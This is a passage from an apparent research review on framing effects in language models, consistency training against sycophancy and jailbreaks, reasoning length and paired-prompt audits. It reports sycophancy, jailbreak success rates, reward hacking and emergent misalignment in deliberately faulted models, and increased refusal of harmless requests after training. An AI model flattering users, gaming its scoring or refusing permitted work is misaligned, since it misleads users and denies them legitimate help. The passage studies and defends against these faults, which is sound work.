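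The comparison within Olmo is still informative because the developers trained the Instruct version from an early copy of the Think version, so the two share all of their pretraining and some post-training. Ge and colleagues fitted a formula to the models' choices in which one parameter, capped at 1,000, measures how reliably a model picks the option it values more when losses are at stake. It was 509 for the early Think model and 130 for the first Instruct model trained from it. Ge and colleagues warn against reading such estimates precisely, but the drop suggests that further training made the model's choices less reliable. Think also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the difference may come from that extra computation as well as from what each version learned.

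## Training a model to ignore irrelevant wording

Unlike cross-tuning, consistency training directly targets how a model responds to wording. It adjusts the model's weights, which Valign left unchanged, until the model responds the same way with and without an irrelevant cue.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of the method on sycophancy and jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The researchers call the prompt without the cue the *clean prompt* and the prompt with it the *wrapped prompt*. In their sycophancy example, the clean prompt is "What is 2+2?", with 5 as option A and 4 as option B. In the wrapped prompt, the user first says they like answer A and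 asks what the model thinks.

The first version, *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues introduced in an earlier paper, trains the model on its own replies. The model answers the clean prompt with its original weights, and this reply becomes the training target, so nobody has to write or mark answers. Training then presents the wrapped prompt and adjusts the weights to make each token of that reply more probable. If the model answered B to the plain question, it learns to answer B after the user says they like A.

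It matters that the saved replies come from the model itself. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on unmodified MMLU questions fell from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent when Irpan and colleagues trained it on replies from the older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Matching the activations

The second version, *activation consistency training* (ACT), works on the model's activations while it reads the prompt. To test whether this was likely to help, Irpan and colleagues first patched activations from clean prompts into Gemma 2 2B while it read the wrapped versions. The model avoided the suggested wrong answer 49 per cent of the time without patching, 65 per cent with only layer 20 patched, and 86 per cent with every layer patched.

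The last figure is about as high as it could be. Gemma 2 2B gets 39 per cent of MMLU questions wrong with no suggestion. If those errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick any given one 13 per cent of the time and avoid it 87 per cent of the time.

Patching needs the clean prompt every time, and a deployed model has only the prompt the user typed. ACT therefore trains the model to produce the clean activations itself. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

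ℓ = average over *t* and *l* of ‖*h*(wrapped) − *h*₀(clean)‖².

Here *h* is the residual-stream vector at token position *t* after layer *l* in the model being trained, and *h*₀ is the corresponding vector in the original model. If the clean vector were (3, 1) and the wrapped vector (2, 3), the squared distance would be 1 + 4 = 5. The clean vectors stay fixed, so training can only move the wrapped ones towards them.

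The average covers only the ending that both prompts share. In the arithmetic example, that is the whole question and its options. The words about liking answer A are left out because they have no counterpart in the clean prompt. Any shared text before a cue needs no training, because the activations there are already identical. Irpan and colleagues also tried training at every position, but the model's behaviour became unstable. When the added text comes last, the shared ending may be only the token that marks the end of the prompt, which leaves little to train on.

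### How much the training helped

For sycophancy, the test questions came from MMLU and the training questions from three other question sets. The table gives the percentage of wrapped questions on which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer, followed by its accuracy on unmodified MMLU.

| Model | Untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
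| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

Both methods clearly helped the Gemma models, but neither removed the effect. Accuracy fell little or not at all, except when ACT was used on the smallest Gemma model. By the same estimate as before, Gemma 3 27B would avoid a given wrong option about 94 per cent of the time with no suggestion, so ACT closed a little under half of the gap. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the gap was smaller, BCT closed perhaps 30 per cent of it and ACT made almost no difference. ACT was much less effective than the patching it imitates, since Gemma 2 2B reached 64 per cent after ACT training and 86 per cent with patching.

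BCT prevented jailbreaks much better than ACT did. Averaged over two test sets, jailbreaks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 57.5 per cent of the time before training, 38.1 per cent after ACT and 5.7 per cent after BCT. But BCT also made the model refuse more requests that merely looked harmful. It answered 93.8 per cent of these before training, 88.3 per cent after ACT and 75.5 per cent after BCT. There were only 191 such requests, and the test sets' creators chose them for their resemblance to harmful ones, so the increase in refusals is probably smaller in ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce these refusals.

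### Consistent answers from different internal states

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT changed Gemma 3 4B in different ways. As BCT made the model's replies to clean and wrapped prompts more alike, the distance between the activations for those prompts rose. ACT kept the activations close together but barely reduced the loss that BCT minimises. Both methods reduced sycophancy.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a similar division after adding two further methods. One matches the activations inside the feed-forward networks, and the other matches attention patterns, meaning how much weight each attention head gives to each earlier token. Training with ACT or either new method reduced the losses of the other two, whereas training with BCT mainly reduced its own loss.

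Gautam and colleagues also compared how each method had changed Gemma 3 4B's activations on 300 questions with suggested answers. The average changes made by the three internal methods pointed in similar directions. BCT's change was unrelated to theirs in the outputs of attention and the feed-forward networks, and in deeper layers it pointed the opposite way. Yet blocking the change in the residual stream at a middle layer removed nearly all of the steering effect for all four methods, so BCT doesn't just correct the answer in the final layers. They stress that they have not established a complete causal mechanism.

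BCT made the model's answers more consistent across wordings while its activations moved further apart. The user's suggestion still affects the activations but has less influence on the answer. The conditioning reading allows this, but it would be ruled out by a stronger version of the claim that framing-dependent reasoning is fixed, in which answers must depend on the wording for as long as the activations do. However, the distance between activations adds up differences in every direction, including many with no bearing on the answer, so the activations could have moved closer together in the few directions that matter while the total rose.

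The distance between activations is therefore a poor measure of whether training has worked. By that measure, BCT made Gemma 3 4B worse. Because the activations still contain information about the cue, the cue could conceivably influence the model again in a setting the training did not cover.

In a smaller experiment, Irpan and colleagues let ACT update only the second half of Gemma 2 2B's layers. The model avoided the suggested answer 60.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.0 per cent when ACT could update every layer. This suggests that the early layers contribute to sycophancy, whereas Hwang and colleagues suggest that framing acts in the final stages of a model's computation. However, the restricted version also had fewer weights to update, which could explain the difference.

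### Training on the model's own mistakes

In BCT, the saved replies never contain the errors that the model makes when it sees the cue. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models trained this way tend to memorise the surface form of the training examples. In their alternative, the model being trained, called the student, replies to the wrapped prompt at every step of training. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, reads the clean prompt and calculates how probable it would have found each token of the student's reply. For token *y*ₜ, the difference is

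δₜ = log *P*(*y*ₜ | student, wrapped prompt) − log *P*(*y*ₜ | teacher, clean prompt).

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens in the reply. Suppose the user has suggested C and the right answer is D. If the student writes C, with a probability of 60 per cent against the teacher's 10, then δ = ln 6, or about 1.8, and training makes C less likely. If the student writes D, with a probability of 30 per cent against the teacher's 80, then δ is about −1 and training makes D more likely. The correction therefore applies to what the student would have written itself.

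Across three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion was 15.4 per cent before training, 11.2 per cent after BCT and 8.1 per cent after on-policy training. Some of the remaining matches must be ordinary errors, so a better measure subtracts how often the model chooses the same wrong answer without the suggestion. By that measure, on-policy training reduced the effect by 76 to 85 per cent, depending on the model, and BCT by 36 to 72 per cent. The test questions were new but had the same format as the training data.

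The two methods differed most in their side effects. After training against sycophancy with BCT, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on benchmarks of science, mathematics and instruction following. With on-policy training, it stayed within about 7 points of its original scores. Its accuracy on all three benchmarks fell below 10 per cent after BCT against jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues found no such losses in Gemma, and Gautam and colleagues report almost no change on small samples of two general benchmarks. The damage may therefore depend more on how gpt-oss-20b responds to this kind of fine-tuning than on BCT in general.

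Han and colleagues also report a large advantage for their method when an attacker adapts to each trained model, but their figures are inconsistent. They put the success rate of attacks on the BCT models at about 5, 13 and 87 per cent in different parts of the paper. The two methods did about equally well against fixed jailbreaks.

Their third test reverses the usual arrangement by giving the teacher more information than the student. The teacher gets a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, together with a request for a recipe. The student gets only the request and learns to reply as though the fact were in its prompt. The training and test facts came from separate safety domains. On-policy training did better than ordinary fine-tuning in two of three models and matched it in the third. This suggests that training can make a model more readily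 use facts it has already learned, though it might simply have made the models more cautious. Two of them did no worse on similar but harmless requests, while Llama 3.1 8B's score on those fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

### When neither wording is the clean one

All of these methods require identifying which prompt is the clean one. This is easy when the cue is an addition to the question, but impossible when one prompt gives a repayment rate and the other gives the matching default rate, because the two descriptions are equally good starting points. Training on such pairs has to bring the two answers together without using either as the target.

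Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, did this for questions about chest X-rays. They studied MedGemma-4B, a medical model that reads images as well as text, and paired questions such as "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Does this show a pneumothorax?" (a pneumothorax is a collapsed lung). Let *p* be the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" for the original question, and *p*′ the probabilities for the paraphrase. The consistency loss is

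½[*D*(*p*‖*p*′) + *D*(*p*′‖*p*)],

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are equal, and the formula treats both wordings alike.

When trained on this loss alone, the model learned to answer "yes" to every question, which made it perfectly consistent but reduced its accuracy to chance. BCT has some protection against this outcome because its targets are real replies to the clean prompts. Sadanandan and Behzadan prevented it by adding a second term that penalises wrong answers, so they needed the right answer to every training question.

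They trained the model on 500 pairs with LoRA, the light form of fine-tuning used in cross-tuning. Before training, at least one paraphrase changed the model's answer on 23 of 158 test questions (14.6 per cent). After training, this happened on 7 (4.4 per cent). The average gap between the two wordings in the log-odds of "yes" fell from 1.63 to 0.33, so the model's confidence also became steadier. It answered 130 questions correctly, compared with 133 before training.

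The improvement partly carried over to PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays that was not in the training data. The flip rate there fell from 13.6 to 7.8 per cent and accuracy rose from 66.4 to 69.4 per cent. The figures after training do not correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 250, so they may be averages over several runs.

The training is "guided" because Sadanandan and Behzadan chose which layers to train by analysing the model's activations. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature at layer 17 that differed sharply between two wordings of a question about fluid around the lungs. Removing that difference restored the original answer and recovered 28 per cent of the shift in log-odds, compared with 8 per cent for randomly chosen features. They therefore trained layers 15 to 19, which reduced the gap between wordings by 80 per cent. But training layers 0 to 10 reduced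 it more, by 86 per cent, even though the feature was at layer 17. Training layers 25 to 33 reduced it by 63 per cent.

Like Navarro Carranza's paraphrase tests, these results mostly concern the noise floor. Lowering it is useful. The same training loss could also be applied to gain and loss frames, but it would need testing there.

### Framings absent from training

If training removed a general tendency to be swayed by irrelevant wording, a model trained to ignore one kind of cue should also resist others. Gautam and colleagues tested this by training Gemma 3 27B on one problem and measuring several. In the table, sycophancy is the effect of a suggested answer relative to the untrained model. The jailbreak columns give the success rate on one test and the increase in harmful compliance on another. Frustration is a score from 0 to 10 for how distressed the replies sound when a user keeps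 rejecting the model's work. Lower is better in every column.

| Trained against | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks, first test | Jailbreaks, second test | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 4.50 |
| Sycophancy (feed-forward matching) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 5.91 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Gautam and colleagues point out that sycophancy fell from 1.00 to 0.42 after training against jailbreaks, even though the training data contained no examples of sycophancy. This is real transfer, but it is hard to attribute to resistance to jailbreaks, because the trained model did no better than the untrained one on the first jailbreak test. Training against frustration raised the jailbreak success rate on that test from 49 to 87 per cent. The researchers suggest that this second model had learned to stay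 calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

Transfer within one kind of cue was better but still limited. A prompt that lists many facts about a historical or fictional figure can lead a model to answer as that person. After BCT with facts about Hitler, Gemma 3 27B no longer adopted the identity of any of the 43 other figures tested. But none of the consistency methods solved the problem when the facts came after the question instead of before it, which suggests that training had not removed the general tendency to adopt identities. The methods also failed on a separate sycophancy benchmark.

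Training can also have broader effects than researchers intend. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) tried to make models sensitive to framing so that they could be used to simulate how misinformation spreads. They took true and false factual claims and reworded each in five styles, such as an appeal to authority or to general agreement. They then trained the model to label claims as true or false, but gave less weight to errors on false claims in one chosen style (30 per cent of the normal weight in the main experiment).

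De Lima and colleagues looked for a *stability regime*, their term for a range of settings in which the model accepts more false claims in a chosen style while its overall accuracy hardly changes. They report one for Llama 3.1 8B. When the chosen style was an appeal to authority, the average probability of accepting a false claim in that style rose from 0.569 to 0.622. It rose by almost the same amount for claims in their original wording, from 0.529 to 0.585, and by similar amounts in the other four styles. They describe this as partial spillover, but it looks more like a general increase in accepting false claims. The model was also only slightly better than chance at telling true claims from false ones, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

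The same procedure appeared to make Mistral 7B less credulous, which would mean that a method developed on one model can backfire on another. But the measurement is doubtful, because after ordinary training on 100,000 claims, Mistral accepted about 75 per cent of false claims even though its average probability of accepting one was 0.046. It had probably moved most of its probability to tokens other than the two labels. A similar problem distorts log-likelihood scoring. The safer conclusion is that anyone training a framing effect in or out should also test the other framings, and look at decisions as well as probabilities.

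### When the clean answer is wrong

Consistency training uses the model's reply to the clean prompt as the target, so it can teach the model to repeat a bad reply as easily as a good one. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that it could make a model consistently unsafe. For jailbreaks, they used only requests that the model refused without the jailbreak wording. Han and colleagues likewise note that their teacher model must already behave well.

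Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied what happens when the starting model already misbehaves. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have a particular fault, producing 108 faulty models, and applied BCT, ACT and five other consistency methods to each. The other five make a model agree with itself in various ways, such as by sampling several replies and training on the one in which the model is most confident.

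That last kind of method can make a fault more or less common, depending on whether the faulty replies score higher or lower than the good ones. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's replies are sycophantic, and the method picks the most confident of three. If sycophantic replies are always more confident than honest ones, the method picks a sycophantic reply unless all three are honest, which gives 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 per cent. If they are always less confident, it picks one only when all three are sycophantic, which gives 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. Where the experiments showed an improvement, however, fine-tuning a model on its own replies with no selection accounted for much of it.

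The results differed by fault. The better methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, in about 80 per cent of runs, and emergent misalignment in about 75 per cent. Sycophancy usually got worse, and none of the seven methods reduced it in more than 42 per cent of runs. These percentages show how often a fault went up or down, not by how much. Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses faults that come and go with small changes in the prompt and strengthens stable ones.

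The sycophancy result seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, but the models were very different. Africa and Mani trained theirs on mathematics problems in which the user gave the right answer and the model confirmed it, then tested them with users who were wrong. The published example pair is also not closely matched. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, while the wrapped prompt asks the model to check the user's answer, so a reply that fits the first may not be a natural reply to the second.

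### Ignoring wording that matters

In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy data, the user always prefers a wrong answer, so a model could do equally well in training by ignoring only unsupported suggestions or by ignoring all of them. Ignoring all of them may be simpler to learn. ACT could train a model to ignore information it needs. If the text before a question about treatment said that the patient was allergic to penicillin, and someone treated that text as a wrapper, the loss would train the model to process the question as though the warning were absent.

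Some evidence suggests that training against sycophancy can go too far in this way. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, with a user suggesting the right answer but admitting to being unsure. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 per cent of these corrections, while models trained with the paper's own reinforcement learning method accepted 64.8 to 79.6 per cent. These rates are hard to interpret alone, because a model that agreed with everything would accept every correction, and a user who admits to being unsure gives only weak grounds for changing an answer.

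Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separately measured how models give way to a user who offers no evidence and how they revise an answer because of evidence the user supplies. Across several methods, reducing the first often reduced the second, even when the training aimed to improve both. A paper on consistency training has a similar conclusion in its title, *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026).

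A related risk is that paraphrase training could teach a model to ignore wording that changes the answer. "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?" use nearly the same words but have opposite answers for the same X-ray. In a small test with one image, the feature that Sadanandan and Behzadan found at layer 17 was strongly active for the first kind of question and inactive for the second. Their interpretation of the feature is uncertain, because its activity also differed between two questions that both asked whether fluid was present. But if the feature does help the model distinguish these questions, training the model to disregard it could make the model answer "yes" to both. The PadChest test could not detect this error because it contained only questions about whether something was present.

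Training only on irrelevant cues can reward a model for never changing its answer. As in testing, some pairs should include a change that calls for a different answer, such as a user pointing out a real mistake, and training should penalize the model if its answer stays the same.

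## Whether longer reasoning removes the effect

Consistency training changes a model's weights, but someone who can't retrain a model can still let it reason for longer before it answers. Dual-process theories in psychology give some reason to expect this to help. They attribute framing effects in people to quick, associative judgement, which slower deliberation can override. If framing effects in language models have a similar cause, they should weaken as the models reason for longer.

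Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. A model that writes 500 tokens first gets 500 more passes through its layers than one that computes its answer in a single pass, and it can use what it has written. For example, it could convert "4 in 100 default" into "96 in 100 repay" and then compare either figure with a lending rule. But the original wording stays in the prompt and influences the trace as well as the answer.

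### Measuring how much a model reasoned

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested the prediction with 30 management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases. Besides framing and anchoring, these were loss aversion, confirmation bias, availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan because of past investment). Each scenario has a control version and a treatment version, and the model picks an option on a 7-point or 11-point scale. The bias score is

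*s* = *k*(μ_T − μ_C)/(*n* − 1),

where μ_T and μ_C are the average choices in the treatment and control versions over ten runs each, *n* is the number of options, and *k*, as in Itzhak and colleagues' score, makes shifts in the human direction positive. If the average choice on a 7-point scale moves two steps in that direction, *s* is 2/6, or 0.33. The magnitude |*s*| gives the size of the shift regardless of direction.

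Kraishan compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in four families. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, Kraishan switched reasoning on and off in a model with the same weights. Reasoning can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning version of Qwen3, so Kraishan compared them with sibling models that have different weights. The reasoning models ran with limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. Because a limit doesn't determine how much a model reasons, Kraishan also recorded how many reasoning tokens each model used and treated that number as the dose.

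| Model | Tokens used, limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 reasoned equally briefly at every setting, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. So only Claude's results properly test the change from no reasoning to a moderate amount, and its reasoning stayed well below the higher limits.

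The reasoning model did not have a lower average bias in any of the four families. Across the families, the reasoning models' bias was 0.031 larger in magnitude, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.010 to +0.074, so there may be no difference. No model's bias fell reliably as it used more tokens. Claude's stayed flat. Qwen3's fell by an estimated 0.066 with each doubling of the tokens in one statistical model, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

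The magnitudes are mostly between 0.24 and 0.30, so the pooled interval makes a large overall benefit from reasoning unlikely on scenarios like these. It is much weaker evidence about any single bias, since an improvement in one could cancel a deterioration in another. Kraishan found no reliable change in framing with more reasoning, but the test used only five scenarios and could easily have missed a moderate change. With five scenarios, an average change is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 1.24 times the standard deviation of the changes across scenarios, and correcting for six separate tests raises that threshold. The study also doesn't establish a noise floor, so an unknown part of every magnitude is noise.

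The framing scores were unexpectedly in the opposite direction from people's. They averaged −0.336, roughly two steps on a 7-point scale, with an interval from −0.403 to −0.245, and the average was negative in all seven models. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have overcorrected the human tendency, but presents this only as an interpretation.

The seven models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same five scenarios. Other problems give the opposite result. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, all six models, like people, chose the safe option less often under loss wording when they had only the basic description. The drop ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points. The size of the effect also depends on the numbers in the problem. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), the gap in risk-taking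 between loss and gain wording was 0.535 when the chance of a good outcome was 20 per cent and 0.109 when it was 80 per cent.

A mistake in the sign convention could also produce a uniform reversal. The framing score that Itzhak and colleagues used subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, and Kraishan's does the opposite, so the same *k* would give opposite signs. But Kraishan's anchoring scores were in the same direction as the human bias, which counts against a mistake affecting every bias. A sign mistake would not change the magnitudes.

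### A familiar game with the rules swapped

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each serves one year in prison, and if both defect, each serves three. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves five years. When the game is repeated, a strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

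In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) swapped the consequences of the two actions, so that "defect" did what "cooperate" usually does. A player who opens with the mutually beneficial move should choose "cooperate" under the usual rules and "defect" under the swapped ones. Ong tested GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, with and without a request to think step by step, 20 times in each condition. Neither is a reasoning model, so their steps came from the prompt rather than special training. The table shows the percentage of first rounds under the swapped rules in which they chose "defect" or its neutral equivalent.

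| Wording | GPT-4o, with steps | GPT-4o, without | Mistral-Nemo, with steps | Mistral-Nemo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Describes prisoners but doesn't name the game | 35 | 70 | 15 | 0 |
| Neutral: players choose X or Y and lose dollars | 100 | 70 | 75 | 90 |

When the prompt named the game, both models cooperated every time under either set of rules. In their written steps, they recommended tit-for-tat without adjusting it to the new consequences. With neutral wording, both usually changed their choice when the rules changed.

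Thinking step by step had opposite effects on GPT-4o in the other two wordings. When the prompt described prisoners, GPT-4o switched in 7 of 20 runs with step-by-step reasoning and 14 of 20 without it, a difference that just misses statistical significance on an exact test. With neutral wording, it switched in all 20 runs with step-by-step reasoning and 14 of 20 without it. The reasoning seems to have helped GPT-4o apply the rules when the wording was neutral and suggested no familiar answer, but it may have strengthened the familiar answer when the prompt described prisoners.

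In one published trace, GPT-4o correctly wrote that mutual cooperation now meant three years in prison for each player and mutual defection one year, but then stated that a lone defector would go free, as in the usual game. Ong blames this error for the model's decision to cooperate. But under the rules as GPT-4o misstated them, defecting would be better whatever the other player did, so a presumption that one should open by cooperating explains the choice better than the error does.

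Choosing "cooperate" under the swapped rules can be rational, because it shortens the player's sentence in any single round. But the reasons the models wrote were about encouraging cooperation, which that move no longer does. It is also unclear which part of the neutral wording made the difference, because Ong removed the prisoners and the action names and replaced years in prison with dollars all at once.

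### Where reasoning did reduce framing effects

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and found that reasoning models resisted framing better than other models of similar size. It measured resistance as the share of answers not classified as biased. Several of the reasoning models were Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its larger R1 model.

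| Size and family | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.358 | 0.686 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.365 | 0.826 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.415 | 0.705 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.697 | 0.717 |

The advantage is large in the smaller models and almost absent in the largest pair. Knipper and colleagues saw no comparable gain on the other biases. Their scoring adds some uncertainty because software inferred each model's choice from which options its reply mentioned and how positive the nearby words were, and this method could easily misread a long reply.

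Their example of a framing question helps explain the disagreement with Kraishan. A patient has to choose between a surgeon with an 11 per cent mortality rate and one with an 83 per cent success rate. The first surgeon's success rate is 89 per cent, so one line of arithmetic is enough to show that the first surgeon is the better choice.

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, also used problems with a right answer. They gave six models 300 comparisons of quantities, such as how much two people spend, and varied whether the prompt contained the word "more", "less" or "equal". Wrong answers shifted towards whichever word appeared. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect, though less reliably when the model had to write its steps and answer in a fixed data format.

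A model could also settle the gambles in Ge and colleagues' study by calculation, and the reasoning models' choices closely matched those of someone who always maximises the average payoff. This match doesn't appear to come from reinforcement learning. Ge and colleagues compared copies of the Olmo models saved after successive training stages and found no systematic effect from either preference training or reinforcement learning. They suspect that the conversational and reasoning versions diverged earlier, during fine-tuning on example answers.

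These results suggest that reasoning helps most when a few written steps lead to the same answer from either wording. Written rules can make this possible, as arithmetic does. Chun and Elkins found no reliable shift when two reasoning models applied explicit rules to cases with emotional stories. Kraishan's management scenarios mostly call for judgement, so there is no definite answer for longer reasoning to reach. Ong's game fits this pattern less clearly because its rules were explicit but didn't dictate a single right move, and models could fall back on a famous strategy.

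*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* presents decisions both as stories and as mathematics. In most of its stories, a model chooses between a certain result, a 50 per cent chance of twice as much and a 25 per cent chance of four times as much. All three have the same average payoff, so calculating it does not show which to pick. The framing effect is the average level of risk chosen under loss wording minus that under gain wording, on a scale from 0 (safest) to 2 (riskiest). For Claude Sonnet 4, the effect in a border dispute was 0.64 without extended reasoning and 0.56 with it, and in a maritime crisis it was 0.44 without and 0.40 with. OpenAI's o3 correctly worked out the average payoffs about 85 per cent of the time in the military stories and still took more risk under loss wording.

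When the same choices appeared in mathematical notation, o3 and GPT-4o output that the options were equivalent every time, under both frames. This fits the study's proposal that the bias comes from language. But the notation also defined the value of an outcome in a way that made the decision-maker indifferent to risk, which the stories didn't do, and that added rule could be why the effect disappeared.

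The gain and loss versions of the stories aren't strictly matched either. In the gain version of a sports story the score is level, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes to play. A coach that far behind has good reason to gamble, so the models' preference for the riskiest option there is not much of an error.

### Elaborating a frame or checking it

A longer reasoning trace might elaborate the prompt's framing instead of checking it, because the trace starts from the prompt's wording and each sentence affects what is likely to come next. If the model first writes that a team is losing and must act, its next sentence is more likely to be about urgency than about whether the team's figures could also be described as gains. Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers may do little to prevent this because, unlike consistency training, it rewards only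 correct answers to the prompt as worded.

None of these experiments directly tests this hypothesis for gain and loss wording. Two of o3's traces from the military stories are consistent with it. In both, o3 worked out that the three options had equal average payoffs. It then chose to match the other side's move in one case, citing deterrence, and to negotiate in the other, citing a guaranteed gain. But o3 may already have been inclined towards each choice before it wrote its reasons. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) raises the same possibility about a different bias, the tendency to favour an option because of its position in a list. When four small models reasoned step by step, that bias grew in three and reversed in the fourth.

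Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the hypothesis in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, where they gave models trivial questions worded like famous puzzles. In one, the model is told that in a room of *n* people there is a 50.7 per cent chance that at least two share a birthday, and is asked how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. In their reasoning traces, the models typically named the puzzle the question resembled, then applied that puzzle's complicated solution.

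OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added irrelevant mathematical statements, apparently because these made the puzzle harder to recognise. This supports the view that familiar wording, rather than distraction in general, triggered the wrong method. But the questions test whether a model recognises a puzzle, not whether it treats two descriptions of the same facts alike. And because Gema and colleagues only read the traces and didn't alter them, they can't show that the opening sentence caused the error.

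A more direct test would insert the first few sentences of a trace written under gain wording into a run with loss wording, and see whether the decision matches the frame of the inserted sentences or that of the prompt. Another would ask the model to restate the problem in the opposite frame before deciding, and compare that with asking it to write the same amount of unrelated text. Kraishan tested a similar instruction for anchoring, telling models to restate every number in the prompt before they answered. The bias fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average from about 0.16, and the result was just short of statistical significance.

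## Checking a deployed model with paired prompts

Someone who relies on a commercial model usually can't retrain it or see its activations, but they can measure how much its decisions depend on wording, using only its answers to matched pairs of prompts. Researchers have tried most of the steps in such an audit, and several studies show what goes wrong when one is missing.

### Writing the pairs

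The auditor should start with decisions that the system makes in practice and where a mistake would do harm, because the effect of framing can differ sharply between cases. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* found that when models could read extra information about their options, nearly all of the remaining framing effect in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, an outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". An audit without that scenario would have found a gap of at most 3 points between gain and loss wording.

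A language model can draft a matched pair for each decision, but people should check that the two prompts are equivalent, because the model that graded FRAGILE gave full marks to a rewrite that turned a possible disaster into a certain one. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* used a more careful procedure. GPT-5 drafted 288 scenarios in which someone needs advice on health, money, education and work, or consumer rights, and the researchers kept 240. Software checked that the two probabilities in each pair were exact complements, such as 60 and 40 per cent. Two people then checked that both versions described the same decision and consequences, and that neither sounded more severe than the change of frame required. The researchers revised any scenario that failed and reviewed it again. Reviewers should check the pairs before anyone runs the deployed model on them, because a reviewer who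 knows that a pair caused a flip may look harder for a fault in it.

The auditor also needs several wordings of each frame to separate the frame's effect from that of a particular sentence. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing*, before the models read anything extra, the gap between gain and loss wording varied by 7 to 50 points across paraphrases, depending on the model. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which tests models under instructions ranging from prohibitive to permissive, adds a formal and a conversational version of each instruction, and its researchers checked that the new versions did not introduce a reward or a penalty.

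Comparing different wordings of the same frame gives the noise floor, which is hard to guess in advance. It was about 20 per cent for Llama in FRAGILE. But in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a study of clinical decisions, paraphrases caused no more flips than rerunning the same prompt, even though some were meant to replace every word. Flips became much more common when the researchers reversed the ethical value in the case. An audit should also include a change of this kind, to catch a model whose answers don't depend on the content of the prompt.

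### Running the test

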